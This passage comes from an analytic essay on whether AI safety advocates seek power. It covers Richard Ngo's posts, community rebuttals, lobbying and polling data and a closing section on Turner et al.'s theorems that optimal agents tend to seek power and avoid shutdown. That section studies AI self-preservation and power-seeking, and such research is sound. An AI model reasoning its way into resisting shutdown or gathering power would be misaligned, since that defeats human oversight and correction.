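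The first version of the post did not mention that Ngo worked at OpenAI, and readers noticed the omission. One pointed out that OpenAI was trying to gain drastically more power than any company before it, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop that. Ngo added a disclosure and wrote that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, but that the public already takes this for granted. He had a real conflict of interest in 2024, but it explains less of his position now because he has since left OpenAI and criticized AI companies far more harshly.

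Other readers denied that there was a single community to accuse. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said that Open Philanthropy could not fund his group. He said he had spent much of the previous year and a half trying to reform EA, and had also taken steps to get the EA community to shut down. In his view, some of these groups were trying to eradicate one another. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian insisting that he shared no power base with the Baptists. He said it is useful to call "the US government" a centre of power even though its two parties fight bitterly, and that safety groups tend to unite in support of research, public warnings and AI legislation.

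The existence of rival factions counts against a critic like Wang, who alleges coordination, but not against the claim that safety advocates seek power, because two groups that fight each other can both be seeking it.

### Defence mechanisms and the loop of fear

Ngo's second claim is that the world has strong defence mechanisms against structural power-seeking. People push back when they think a group is trying to gain power, whatever its stated motive. His examples are the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of companies that withheld their models, the conspiratorial style of some journalism about AI safety, AI ethics researchers asking whose values AI systems would have, and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He says people often look past the argument for a policy and ask how it would affect the balance of power. He considers this habit useful because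 people who want power usually have an argument ready.

This partly explains why proof of sincerity has helped the advocates so little. Alexander could show that Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence years before he had an AI company to profit from it, but that evidence matters little to someone who judges policies by who ends up in charge.

The resistance is less reliable than Ngo suggests, though. One reader brought up the Gates Foundation, which has a great deal of money, seeks more from other billionaires, influences the development of technology and sometimes lobbies the dozens of governments it works with. It has met some resistance, including conspiracy theories, but has kept its influence for decades. A group can evidently gather a lot of power in the open if enough people like how it uses that power.

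The third claim in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* is that strategies that depend on gaining power will become riskier. People who took AI seriously early could turn small investments of money and effort into great influence later. But as others come to see control over AI as power worth having, they will fight for it, and some will be much better at that than a group of researchers. This forecast dates from 2024, and by September 2026 the advocates' opponents included the president of the United States.

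Ngo proposed putting more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also wanted advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about their competence, since he expected the risks to become obvious to more people as AI improved. Another reader joked that the next post would have to cover society's defence mechanisms against people who pursue legitimacy. Efforts to inform the public later did draw this kind of attack, when Sacks called the safety groups' work propaganda paid for by donors.

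Some time after publishing, Ngo added a paragraph that he thought might be the most important in practice. It concerns people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. They need a plan that is sufficient by itself, and other people threaten any such plan because they may be unreasonable enough to ruin it. So the planner tries to control them. They resist, the plan starts to fail, and the planner becomes more frightened and tries harder to control them. This can happen even if no one involved enjoys power. Ngo suggests instead making contributions that improve the odds if the rest of the world cooperates, and accepting that it might not.

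In the discussion he turned this into a rule for designing policy: by default, a proposal should fail to address some of the scenarios its author worries about, with 20 per cent as an illustrative figure, or leave that share of the work to somebody else. His reason was that trying to cover the last fifth provokes a disproportionate reaction. The obvious objection, for anyone who expects the catastrophe to come from one of the omitted scenarios, is that the proposal would not prevent it.

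Ngo gives no example of the loop being completed. Pro-safety political committees had grown by October 2026, after months of attacks from the industry and the White House. That growth would fit the loop, but it would equally fit an ordinary contest in which one side raises money because the other side has. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether fear had made the advocates ask for more control than they wanted before.

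### What caused the backlash

Ngo argued in July 2024 that safety advocates had created some of their own opposition. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), he said, had come together to defend open-source AI, partly because safety advocates had attacked it. He warned that this might lead directly to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation, and called it a "massive own goal".

A reader replied that accelerationists care about open source mainly as a means to maximum speed, which safety advocates do not want. The two groups would therefore have clashed over the first serious proposal for regulation even if no one had mentioned open models.

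Ngo answered that disagreement is different from organised politics. Silicon Valley had had grievances against the Democrats for a decade, he said, but had only recently organised to act on them. He thought AI safety had given a scattering of anonymous Twitter accounts an enemy to unite against. He had seen e/acc versions of the "come and take it" flag that featured computer chips. He also knew principled libertarians who had moved towards the accelerationists over SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He suggested that without such a convenient enemy, the same energy might have gone into a general campaign for innovation with no particular focus on AI.

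When the reader asked for more evidence, Ngo said he couldn't think of any that he could easily show. He relied on his impressions as one of the few people with friends on both sides. He also thought the fight over open source was barely worth having, because if a catastrophe is most likely to come from a large laboratory or a government, restricting open models addresses a minor risk while the main one remains. Someone objected that he seemed to imagine open source as small groups of hackers, when the largest supplier of open models was Meta, whose newest model rivalled the best available.

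Mike Levine later put the opposing case more bluntly, in reply to a similar argument on the EA Forum. He argued that blaming safety advocates for starting the conflict treats an unregulated industry as natural and any attempt at oversight as aggression. In his view, the industry's commercial interests and dislike of responsibility were there from the start, and the advocates' influence-seeking at most activated them. He also thought the industry's campaigners would attack EA even if it sought no influence, because they expect the attacks to help them win. As evidence that they would say whatever helped their side, he cited their use of money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, to accuse Alex Bores, a New York politician who favours AI regulation, of being too close to Palantir.

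A third explanation is that neither side is to blame. A LessWrong user who later reviewed Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* found no fault with its facts but gave it a score of zero, arguing that Ngo had underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid. The reviewer argued that American voters have sorted themselves so thoroughly into two camps that any issue that becomes prominent will divide them. On this view, advocates need their issue to be prominent to get laws passed, so they have to accept some polarisation, however cooperative they are.

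Ngo and Levine both think the opposition was latent until something activated it, but they disagree about whether something else would have activated it anyway. Later events support Levine's view of the motive. The officials who attacked effective altruism in September 2026 hardly mentioned open source and talked instead about a slowdown, China, the military and "doomers". When opponents change their reasons but keep their conclusion, they probably didn't reach it through those reasons. But Ngo has a point, because without the influence-seeking the industry would still have had a motive to attack but much less material to use. The White House memo about Anthropic, Weiss-Blatt's map of funders and Wang's article all consist largely of donors, posts and family ties.

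### Acting at scale

In a talk at a 2024 effective altruism conference in Boston, which he published the following March, Ngo asked what a movement needs once it has power. He divided the history of EA and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out ideas. In the second, they founded and funded organisations. In the third, which includes the collapse of FTX, the launch of ChatGPT and the first government summits on AI safety, their actions began to affect whole countries.

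Ngo thought each wave called for different habits of mind. The first rewarded people who thought about consequences and ignored convention. The second rewarded big bets, because a failed start-up costs its backers only what they put in, but it also required firm rules against lying and manipulation. In the third, big bets are much more dangerous. A movement that shapes national regulation can do as much harm as good, so whether its effect is positive matters more than how large it is. Ngo argued that rules are no longer enough either, because politics has few clear lines and a person can do a lot of damage without crossing one. He wanted people whose character others could rely on, and did not want people driven by guilt and a sense of heroic responsibility to be in charge of anything sensitive.

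Ngo used environmentalism as a warning. He made the deliberately provocative claim that the environmental movement had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he told his audience to take his claims at about 80 per cent of their stated strength. He also credited the movement with directing money into solar energy. The claim about climate change is far too strong, since countries burned coal and oil on a vast scale before nuclear power existed. The milder claim that opposition to nuclear power kept some countries burning more fossil fuel is enough to support his warning. He then listed ways in which AI safety might similarly backfire. It could speed up AI, hold back useful research by restricting open models, or centralise control over AI so thoroughly that it made an AI takeover easier.

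### Pessimization

Two years later, Ngo (2026) took up the first item on that list in the essay *What just happened?*, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing the technology they feared. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably do the large-scale calculation this would take. He concludes that nobody should give great power to people who pessimize, or to a community that fails to hold them accountable.

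Much of his evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a step towards better ways of supervising AI. It also made the models far more useful. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from one more than 100 times larger that had only learned from examples. Another project, WebGPT, let a model search the internet. Its leader presented it as alignment work, on the theory that a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

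Ngo finds the same pattern at the other two leading companies. DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and in 2020 helped start its first large one. Anthropic's first paper described building a general AI assistant as a direct way to tackle alignment, but Ngo notes that Anthropic was creating the assistant to have something to align.

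He thinks two failures made this possible. One was a style of argument in which researchers justified their work by its marginal effect on an imagined future. Since there are many possible futures, anyone can find one in which the job they want would help. Ngo's best example is the "overhang" argument, which holds that if computing power or easy discoveries pile up unused, someone will eventually use them all at once and AI will advance dangerously fast, so it is safer to make progress now. Various people applied this to algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI. Ngo points out that if people speed up every input to progress because they expect some other input to limit it, eventually nothing will be left to limit it.

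The other failure was social. Members of the community were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and had strong norms of charity towards one another, so they rarely accused anyone of fooling themselves. They gave Altman and, to a lesser extent, Amodei the benefit of the doubt for years.

Ngo still thinks alignment researchers are more earnest about their effect on the world than any comparable group, and he knows of no group that size that could resist the corrupting effects of this much power. But he concludes that they can no longer claim a "moral right" to seek power to do good. In 2024 he described their conduct but declined to judge it. Here he adds something like a claim that their efforts are misdirected, which brings his charge closer to Carlsmith's picture of a system that gains power while pursuing flawed objectives.

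### The dispute over the history

Some of the people Ngo was criticising replied in the comments on the essay. One was Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. He agreed that he was following the same policy as Christiano and that he should drop it if it had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown that it had. Marks argued that progress on alignment will nearly always make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. He also argued that the situation could have been much worse, with AI systems that did far more damage, reasoned in a form nobody could read, or were useless for investigating other AI systems. Ngo replied that most of what had gone well was luck.

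A commenter named Lukas argued that Ngo had not shown that the people in the essay had failed by their own standards. They mostly believed that faster progress was bad but that other benefits could outweigh the harm, so Ngo would have to compare the two, which he had said he couldn't do. Another commenter, Tom, suggested a narrower charge. These researchers had set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and they had plausibly done worse at this than if they had simply refused to do capabilities work. A further objection was that this charge uses the wrong baseline. Effective altruists could have done more for animals by ignoring AI, but no one would say that they had therefore pessimized animal welfare.

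Lukas's objection is strong, and Ngo largely accepted it. Ngo said he did not feel able to prove that the costs had outweighed the benefits, and that his main contention was about how much rationalising had gone on. That is a more modest claim than "pessimization" suggests. People can reason badly and still reach a good result, so evidence of self-serving arguments is not evidence that the outcome was the opposite of what anyone wanted.

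Readers also challenged some of Ngo's history. One defended the overhang argument, saying Ngo had misread it as a claim that AI would arrive later. On this commenter's reading, if AI reaches a given level of ability sooner, when the world has fewer chips, progress beyond that level should be slower, which leaves more months to study dangerous systems before they become uncontrollable. Another replied that spending on chips now looks likely to be growing fastest just as AI begins to speed up its own development, which would be about the worst possible timing. Ngo had also cited Amodei's unwillingness to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. He retracted the claim after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had kept the paper back for about six months and that Amodei may have opposed publishing it.

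Ngo also moved somewhat towards thinking that Christiano's work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He said this was because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of easy optimism about alignment, had praised a follow-up paper on learning from human feedback when it appeared. However, a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalled telling everyone involved at the time that the safety case for WebGPT was obviously weak.

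### Norms for people who want power

Ngo objects to people who care about alignment gaining power under false pretences and without the integrity to match, but he does not think they should avoid power altogether. His remedies in *What just happened?* are mostly habits for individuals, because he doesn't believe the field has any institution reliable enough to pass judgement.

Ngo wants people to distrust clever arguments about marginal impact, as a careful investor would distrust a friend who admits the market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. He also wants them to choose as though many others will make the same choice, which would make it harder to justify joining a race because they are the good ones. He thinks they should say publicly which beliefs a big decision rests on, and acknowledge publicly when those beliefs turn out to be false. Ngo says that if Amodei had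 publicly stated that he intended Anthropic not to push the frontier, others could have responded when the company began to do so.

He also thinks the community judges trustworthiness by the wrong signs. Its members tend to trust people who give to charity or stop eating meat, but Bankman-Fried showed that someone can be altruistic and still lack integrity. Ngo sees better evidence in a willingness to turn down money or prestige, or to criticise a powerful person when few others will. He wants members to prefer employers, grantees and allies who will talk honestly about what went wrong.

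In the comments he went further and proposed that the community should presume rationalisation whenever someone appeals to an outcome nobody can check, unless that person has shown a lot of integrity. Lukas thought this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. It would also shift power to whoever decides who has integrity, which is an important role in a small field with a few large funders.

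Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies complex systems of AI agents, raised a harder problem, which is that restraint can go unrecognised. He said that at a retreat in early 2023 his group discussed several ideas that would have made language models more capable, and chose not to write about them. By his account, the group got almost no credit for this and for some years had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo's model of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and then warned the public with the authority of a former insider. Someone with more foresight would never have joined, and few people would have heard of them. Kulveit's point also applies to Ngo, who agreed that the money and standing he got from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of his advice.

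If Kulveit is right, the way the community awards trust favours people who sought power first and had second thoughts later. Ngo answers that small groups that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, as the early rationalists did with few members and little money. Funding for Kulveit's group has grown since the start of 2026, but he doesn't think this changes the basic problem.

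### How the pull feels from inside

In *What just happened?*, Ngo applies the charge to himself, writing that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress towards general AI would reduce the overhang of unused computing power, and flinching from the thought that Altman might not mean it. Later he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that overhang. While rereading an old post by another researcher, Adam Shimi, about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, Ngo found that he had voted it down as strongly as the site allowed. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI.

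The fear was more organised at DeepMind, according to a commenter who worked in its communications and policy department from 2018. The department advised researchers who were asked about the risk of human extinction to call such talk alarmism from science fiction, say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and change the subject to health or climate. Loosening this guidance took months of internal campaigning. Middle managers resisted because they wanted to avoid controversy, though the company's leaders had not asked them to. The commenter declined to say much more, explaining that the training in caution was still too ingrained.

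Marks said that he publishes less of his research than he used to, and conceded that this might be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work is dull or involves Anthropic's private methods. But some of it makes models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race.

Abraham Rowe gives the most candid account in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026). About six months before FTX collapsed, he drafted but never published a post about his concerns with Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress, which many effective altruists supported. The movement was receiving a lot of money at the time, and he felt that its standards were slipping. In May 2026 he wrote that he felt this way again, because the community expected a large amount of money from Anthropic's staff and investors. He said that Anthropic was a legitimate company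 and that he did not suspect fraud. But people had offered him jobs that paid far more than he needed and did no clear good, and had told him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000.

Rowe was about to leave his job to start a small charity, which he and others had judged the most useful thing he could do. When he imagined his other offers bringing him no closer to power, or paying only what he already earned, they lost all their appeal. He took this as a sign that something in him was going wrong, and he was disturbed that the temptation came from the community that had once helped him resist it.

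One reader, who works on global health in Uganda, replied that even a tiny amount of power in his own field had begun to affect him. Another was doubtful. The people he knew who had gone from AI safety to building more capable models had never been very worried about extinction, so he saw no corruption to explain. Someone answered that intelligent people who had been corrupted would seem thoughtful and have reasons that were hard to dismiss, just as honest people would. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no way to tell the two apart. Rowe's test is better because it could have come out the other way, but only the person with the job offer can run it.

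## The defence of seeking influence

Few safety advocates deny that they want influence. Their defenders say that seeking it is ordinary politics, that AI companies would otherwise meet little resistance, that the public wants rules for AI, and that the stakes are high enough to justify it. These arguments are independent and justify different things. For example, someone can think advocates may lobby Congress like everyone else without thinking they should be in charge of anything.

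### Ordinary politics

Every cause with a budget raises money, hires people who believe in it and tries to get some of them into useful jobs. A reader of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* asked Ngo whether he would discourage a hypothetical Alice from going to networking events to get a job in housing policy. The reader thought that Alice would offend nobody and provoke no resistance, and that most people would find it ridiculous to call her behaviour power-seeking.

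Ngo answered with the paradox of the heap, an ancient puzzle about vague words. One grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains are, though no single grain makes the difference. Similarly, Alice is not seeking power when she goes to one event, but she is if she takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find. He said the fair comparison is with something Alice does much more than the people around her.

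The reader also suspected Ngo of switching between the bold claim that gaining influence provokes resistance whatever the method, and the modest claim, which the reader accepted, that some methods have social drawbacks that advocates underestimate. Ngo stood by the bold claim. He said that a skilful individual can often gain power without provoking anyone, but a movement mostly can't. For example, he said, a movement has to recruit politically shrewd people, who weaken its original truth-seeking culture.

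Many people can build a heap together, a point Ngo did not use. If several hundred people like Alice each go to a few events, apply for a fellowship and take a job in Congress, none of them has done anything unusual, yet their movement may have gained a great deal of influence. So the ordinary-politics defence can be right about every member and still leave open whether their combined influence is too large.

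But the paradox also gives no way to say where a heap begins, and Horizon's is modest by Washington's standards. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that the US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists working on AI among other issues in 2025. Horizon had placed slightly more than 80 fellows in four years. The two are not equivalent, because fellows work inside the offices that lobbyists have to visit, but anyone who finds Horizon sinister ought to question the Chamber's influence too. Some people do object to both. Pointing out that a practice is common in Washington is a good answer to the claim that safety advocates are peculiar, but a poor one to people who dislike how Washington works.

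### The companies' power

The companies that build advanced AI want far more influence than safety advocates do. One advocate argued in 2023 that harms from biased software and the risk of human extinction have the same root, which is that a few companies impose risks on everyone else without asking. On this view, the companies' power must be met with opposing power, and advocates who stay out of politics leave it to the companies. Much of the public also suspects the companies of seeking power. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of American adults said AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power".

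The companies have a very large advantage in lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client that lobbied on AI in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82 per cent, while unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the main safety-minded groups in Washington, spent less than half that, $2.81 million, in roughly two years from April 2024, according to Legis1 (2026).

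Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that all of the money was on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration, because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI and some companies want more oversight. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on lobbying that covered AI safety standards among other issues. On the campaign side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the pro-safety group said in June it had raised more than $80 million.

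Lobbying disclosures also miss much of what safety donors pay for. Open Philanthropy's two grants to CSET totalled $97 million, about three-quarters of the nearly $130 million that Washington lobbyists earned from AI work in 2025, as estimated in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. CSET spreads its money over several years and does research, not lobbying. But a comparison of lobbying alone omits think tanks and fellowships, where safety donors' money achieves the most in Washington. The companies probably have more influence overall, but their advantage is smaller than the lobbying figures suggest.

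A larger problem is that their opponents make the same argument. The two men who run Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that they were building the "counterforce". Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes them and notes that the safety side's political committees had less money. If each side may seek enough power to balance the other, and each judges for itself how much power the other has, neither has a reason to stop seeking more.

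Abstaining would not end the contest for influence, though. The commentator Anton Leicht wrote in *The Flood* in mid-2026 that AI politics would have plenty of money "even if every last safetyist abstains". He expected the stock-market listings of AI companies to make many safety-minded employees very rich. He admitted that readers might find his advice on how to spend that money undemocratic and elitist. He also disliked how it looked, and said he would have preferred campaign finance reform.

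The argument from need justifies a counterweight to the AI companies, but some advocates have sought more than that. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant that put Karnofsky on its board. The argument cannot justify funding one of the companies unless OpenAI was different from the others, and that claim has become harder to defend.

### Public support

Defenders can also say that they want what most people want. The University of Southern California polled 2,980 Americans in October 2026, and 76 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of people who use AI every day, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing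 too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

Support on this scale is hard to reconcile with Sankar's picture of a vanguard that imposes its will on ordinary Americans. It also holds up when questions mention a drawback. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 per cent and strict regulation for 33 per cent, while 23 per cent were not sure. A month later, a Change Research survey that made people choose found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). Without the voters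 who were unsure, the March split is 57 to 43, so the two results are closer than they look.

Public support is weaker when poll questions come closer to the advocates' own agenda. Many advocates want an international agreement to slow AI down, but when Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, 51 per cent chose coordination and 49 per cent independence. It is also unclear how many people share the advocates' central fear of human extinction. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44 per cent put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, but that option combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so people worried only about scams could have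 chosen it.

AI is also not voters' main concern. In the same poll, 21 per cent put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. That was three times the share in the previous December, but 61 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living.

Even overwhelming support for a policy would not authorise particular people to carry it out. Polls also show disagreement about who should be in charge. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33 per cent chose a new federal agency. AI companies and an international organisation had 21 per cent each, and 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

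The preference for independent experts may not amount to support for the safety movement, even though the movement employs many experts. The poll named no organisations, and people who want independence may not have in mind an evaluator that works closely with Anthropic or a research group that depends on one donor's grants. In a differently worded Harvard CAPS/Harris survey, covered by MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

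The best reply to the objection that advocates lack a mandate is that no lobby has one. The Sierra Club can argue for clean air without being elected because the officials it persuades were elected. This defence is strong for advocates who ask a government to act, but it does not help those who would make the decisions themselves, inside a company or a regulator.

### "Our" people in power

Ngo's two proposals, to care more about decision-makers' competence and to build legitimacy, both have drawbacks for the advocates. He explained in the discussion of his post that prioritising competence means trying less hard to get "your" person into power, and prioritising legitimacy makes it harder to get your own ideas adopted when others disagree.

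One commenter thought this was too much to give up. He expected neither proposal to help much and wrote that success would need "something much closer to 'our' people in power". By "our" he meant people with a rare combination of qualities, not the safety movement in general, and he wanted more legitimacy only for the narrow part of the community that he thought was right. Few advocates say this so openly, but the idea will appeal to anyone who expects catastrophe by default and thinks most institutions can't prevent it.

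Ngo replied that the pull toward gaining power was itself the problem. He noted that the same commenter also believed most technical work on AI safety did more harm than good. Someone so pessimistic about everyone else's efforts has, in effect, ruled out every strategy except gaining power. Ngo said this feels to that person like a proportionate response to an extreme situation but looks like a bias to outsiders, because people are especially prone to errors that lead them to conclude their own side should have more power.

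The commenter replied, reasonably, that his strategy and his estimate of doom both followed from his picture of how the situation works, so the strategy did not follow from the estimate. He added that his own biases pushed him away from seeking power. He also argued that Ngo could not settle the matter by pointing to how such beliefs have usually turned out, because deciding which past cases resemble this one also takes judgement. That last point is right, and Ngo would still have to show that other institutions are more capable than the commenter thinks.

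But if whoever controls advanced AI could ruin the future, choosing the wrong people would be as disastrous as having no plan, and the movement has a poor record of choosing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2024 survey of 17 prominent safety experts about their community's mistakes. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong.

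The commenter wanted any gain in power for his side to come with constraints on its later use. He distrusted anyone who said they did not yet know what the power was for but would know when the time came. He called his position "constrained-power-seeking" and said it was not obvious that a good strategy of this kind existed.

### A broad coalition

Other people in the movement share his doubts about the present strategy but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that a large public coalition should replace the small circle of trusted insiders. In Transformer's account, people in the field long assumed that a few very clever people with enough money could save the world without anyone's help or permission, and they kept quiet partly for fear of setting off a race. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money by themselves,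 so they have to ally with people who already have a grievance, such as workers who fear for their jobs, parents, and residents who don't want a data centre next door.

Mass support has mostly not materialised so far. A march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, which is why the coalition's supporters want to start from other worries.

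Leicht objects that a movement taking up every cause will drop the one concern AI safety exists to address. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both. McCoy answers that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law.

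Leicht supports his worry with the example of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, did not address the draft's merits for safety. He thinks the groups were constrained by allies, including unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never have given up the state laws for narrow safety gains. Leicht admits that he is biased because he liked the draft, and he doubts that it would have passed.

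For someone worried about power-seeking, this is a point in the coalition's favour. Unlike a circle of insiders, the safety groups had partners who could refuse, and they gave up something they might otherwise have wanted. Leicht's remedy, more separate safety groups with different politics and donors, would also spread power out, although he recommends it mainly because opponents can easily rally against a single cluster.

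A coalition is still a way of gaining power, and it can be a manipulative one. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". A parent who joins because she worries about chatbots and homework might reasonably ask whether she is an ally or is being used to advance another cause. That depends on whether she gets a say in what the coalition demands.

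Ngo could accept most of this defence without withdrawing his charge. The defenders have shown that seeking some influence is normal, which he never denied. They have not said how much influence would be too much, or why an argument for meeting a senator should also justify taking a seat on the board of an AI company.

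## Whether the theory of AI power-seeking applies to a movement

The claim that safety advocates seek influence for the same reason an AI system would requires a theory that covers both. Bostrom's thesis about instrumental goals is general enough, but he made an exception for agents whose rivals are about as strong as they are, because gaining more resources may not be worth the effort for them. The mathematical versions of the thesis make it easier to see how much that exception matters for advocates, who compete with companies, governments and one another.

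### Power as an average

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it numerically. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to another, sometimes with an element of chance. Each state has a reward, and a goal is a list of these rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

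The best value attainable from a state is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and never makes a mistake. This depends on the goal, so Turner and colleagues average it over many possible goals. They then subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent can do nothing about, and rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit for very patient agents:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

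Here s is the state, V* is the best value attainable from it, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and E is the average over goals. Someone in handcuffs has little power in this sense because they can achieve few goals. Money gives power because it is useful for many different goals.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions. The larger one keeps three final outcomes open, and the smaller one leads to a single, different outcome. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we give each outcome a separate random value, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the larger position includes the best one three times in four. An agent with a random goal will therefore usually choose the larger position, even though it doesn't value power itself.

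The main theorems generalise this last calculation. If a goal favours the smaller position, swapping the value of its one outcome with the value of an outcome on the larger side gives a goal that favours the larger position. Every goal that favours the smaller position has such a partner, so at least half of the ways of assigning the same values to the outcomes must favour the larger position or rank the two equally. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds whatever goals one starts from, provided that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller.

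AI researchers worry about what the theory implies for shutdown. Models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so it is one option against many. For most goals, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, the player should not walk straight into a ghost, even though hardly any of those ways resemble the real scoring.

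### Adding resistance

Nobody in this example resists the agent. Suppose instead that trying for the larger position provokes resistance, and that with probability b the attempt fails and leaves the agent with an outcome worth nothing. The attempt is then worth (1 − b) × 3/4 on average, which is more than 1/2 only if b is below 1/3. The share of possible goals that justify the attempt is also (1 − b) × 3/4, so it falls from three-quarters with no resistance to half when b reaches 1/3.

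Adding more outcomes to the larger side helps little. Its average value cannot exceed 1 however many outcomes it has, so the attempt is not worth making if the chance of ruin is a half or more. An agent already well placed should be more careful still. If it has three outcomes open and could have ten, the attempt raises its average value only when b is below 17.5 per cent.

Failure seldom ruins an advocate, however. Someone who applies unsuccessfully for a congressional fellowship loses a few evenings. If failure in the example leaves the agent with an outcome worth 1/2, the same as if it hadn't tried, then any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. So even this simple model predicts that almost everyone will often seek influence in ways that take little effort and carry little risk, but will make bold attempts only where resistance is weak. Ngo's warning about the world's defence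 mechanisms concerns an intermediate case, in which a failed attempt leaves a movement with more enemies than it had before.

The example omits several things that matter in politics. It treats b as fixed, but real resistance depends on how much power a group seeks and the methods it uses. The agent makes a single, final choice, while advocates gain influence gradually and can stop. The agent also has no allies, whereas a real advocate can get what she wants if someone who agrees with her holds power. Finally, the agent has no preference among means, so it would take the larger position by fraud as readily as by persuasion.

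The assumption of a random goal is the least realistic feature, since advocates have explained at length what they want. A critic who doesn't believe them could reasonably use a random draw to represent his own uncertainty about their goals, but that uncertainty isn't evidence about the advocates.

### What the theorems leave open

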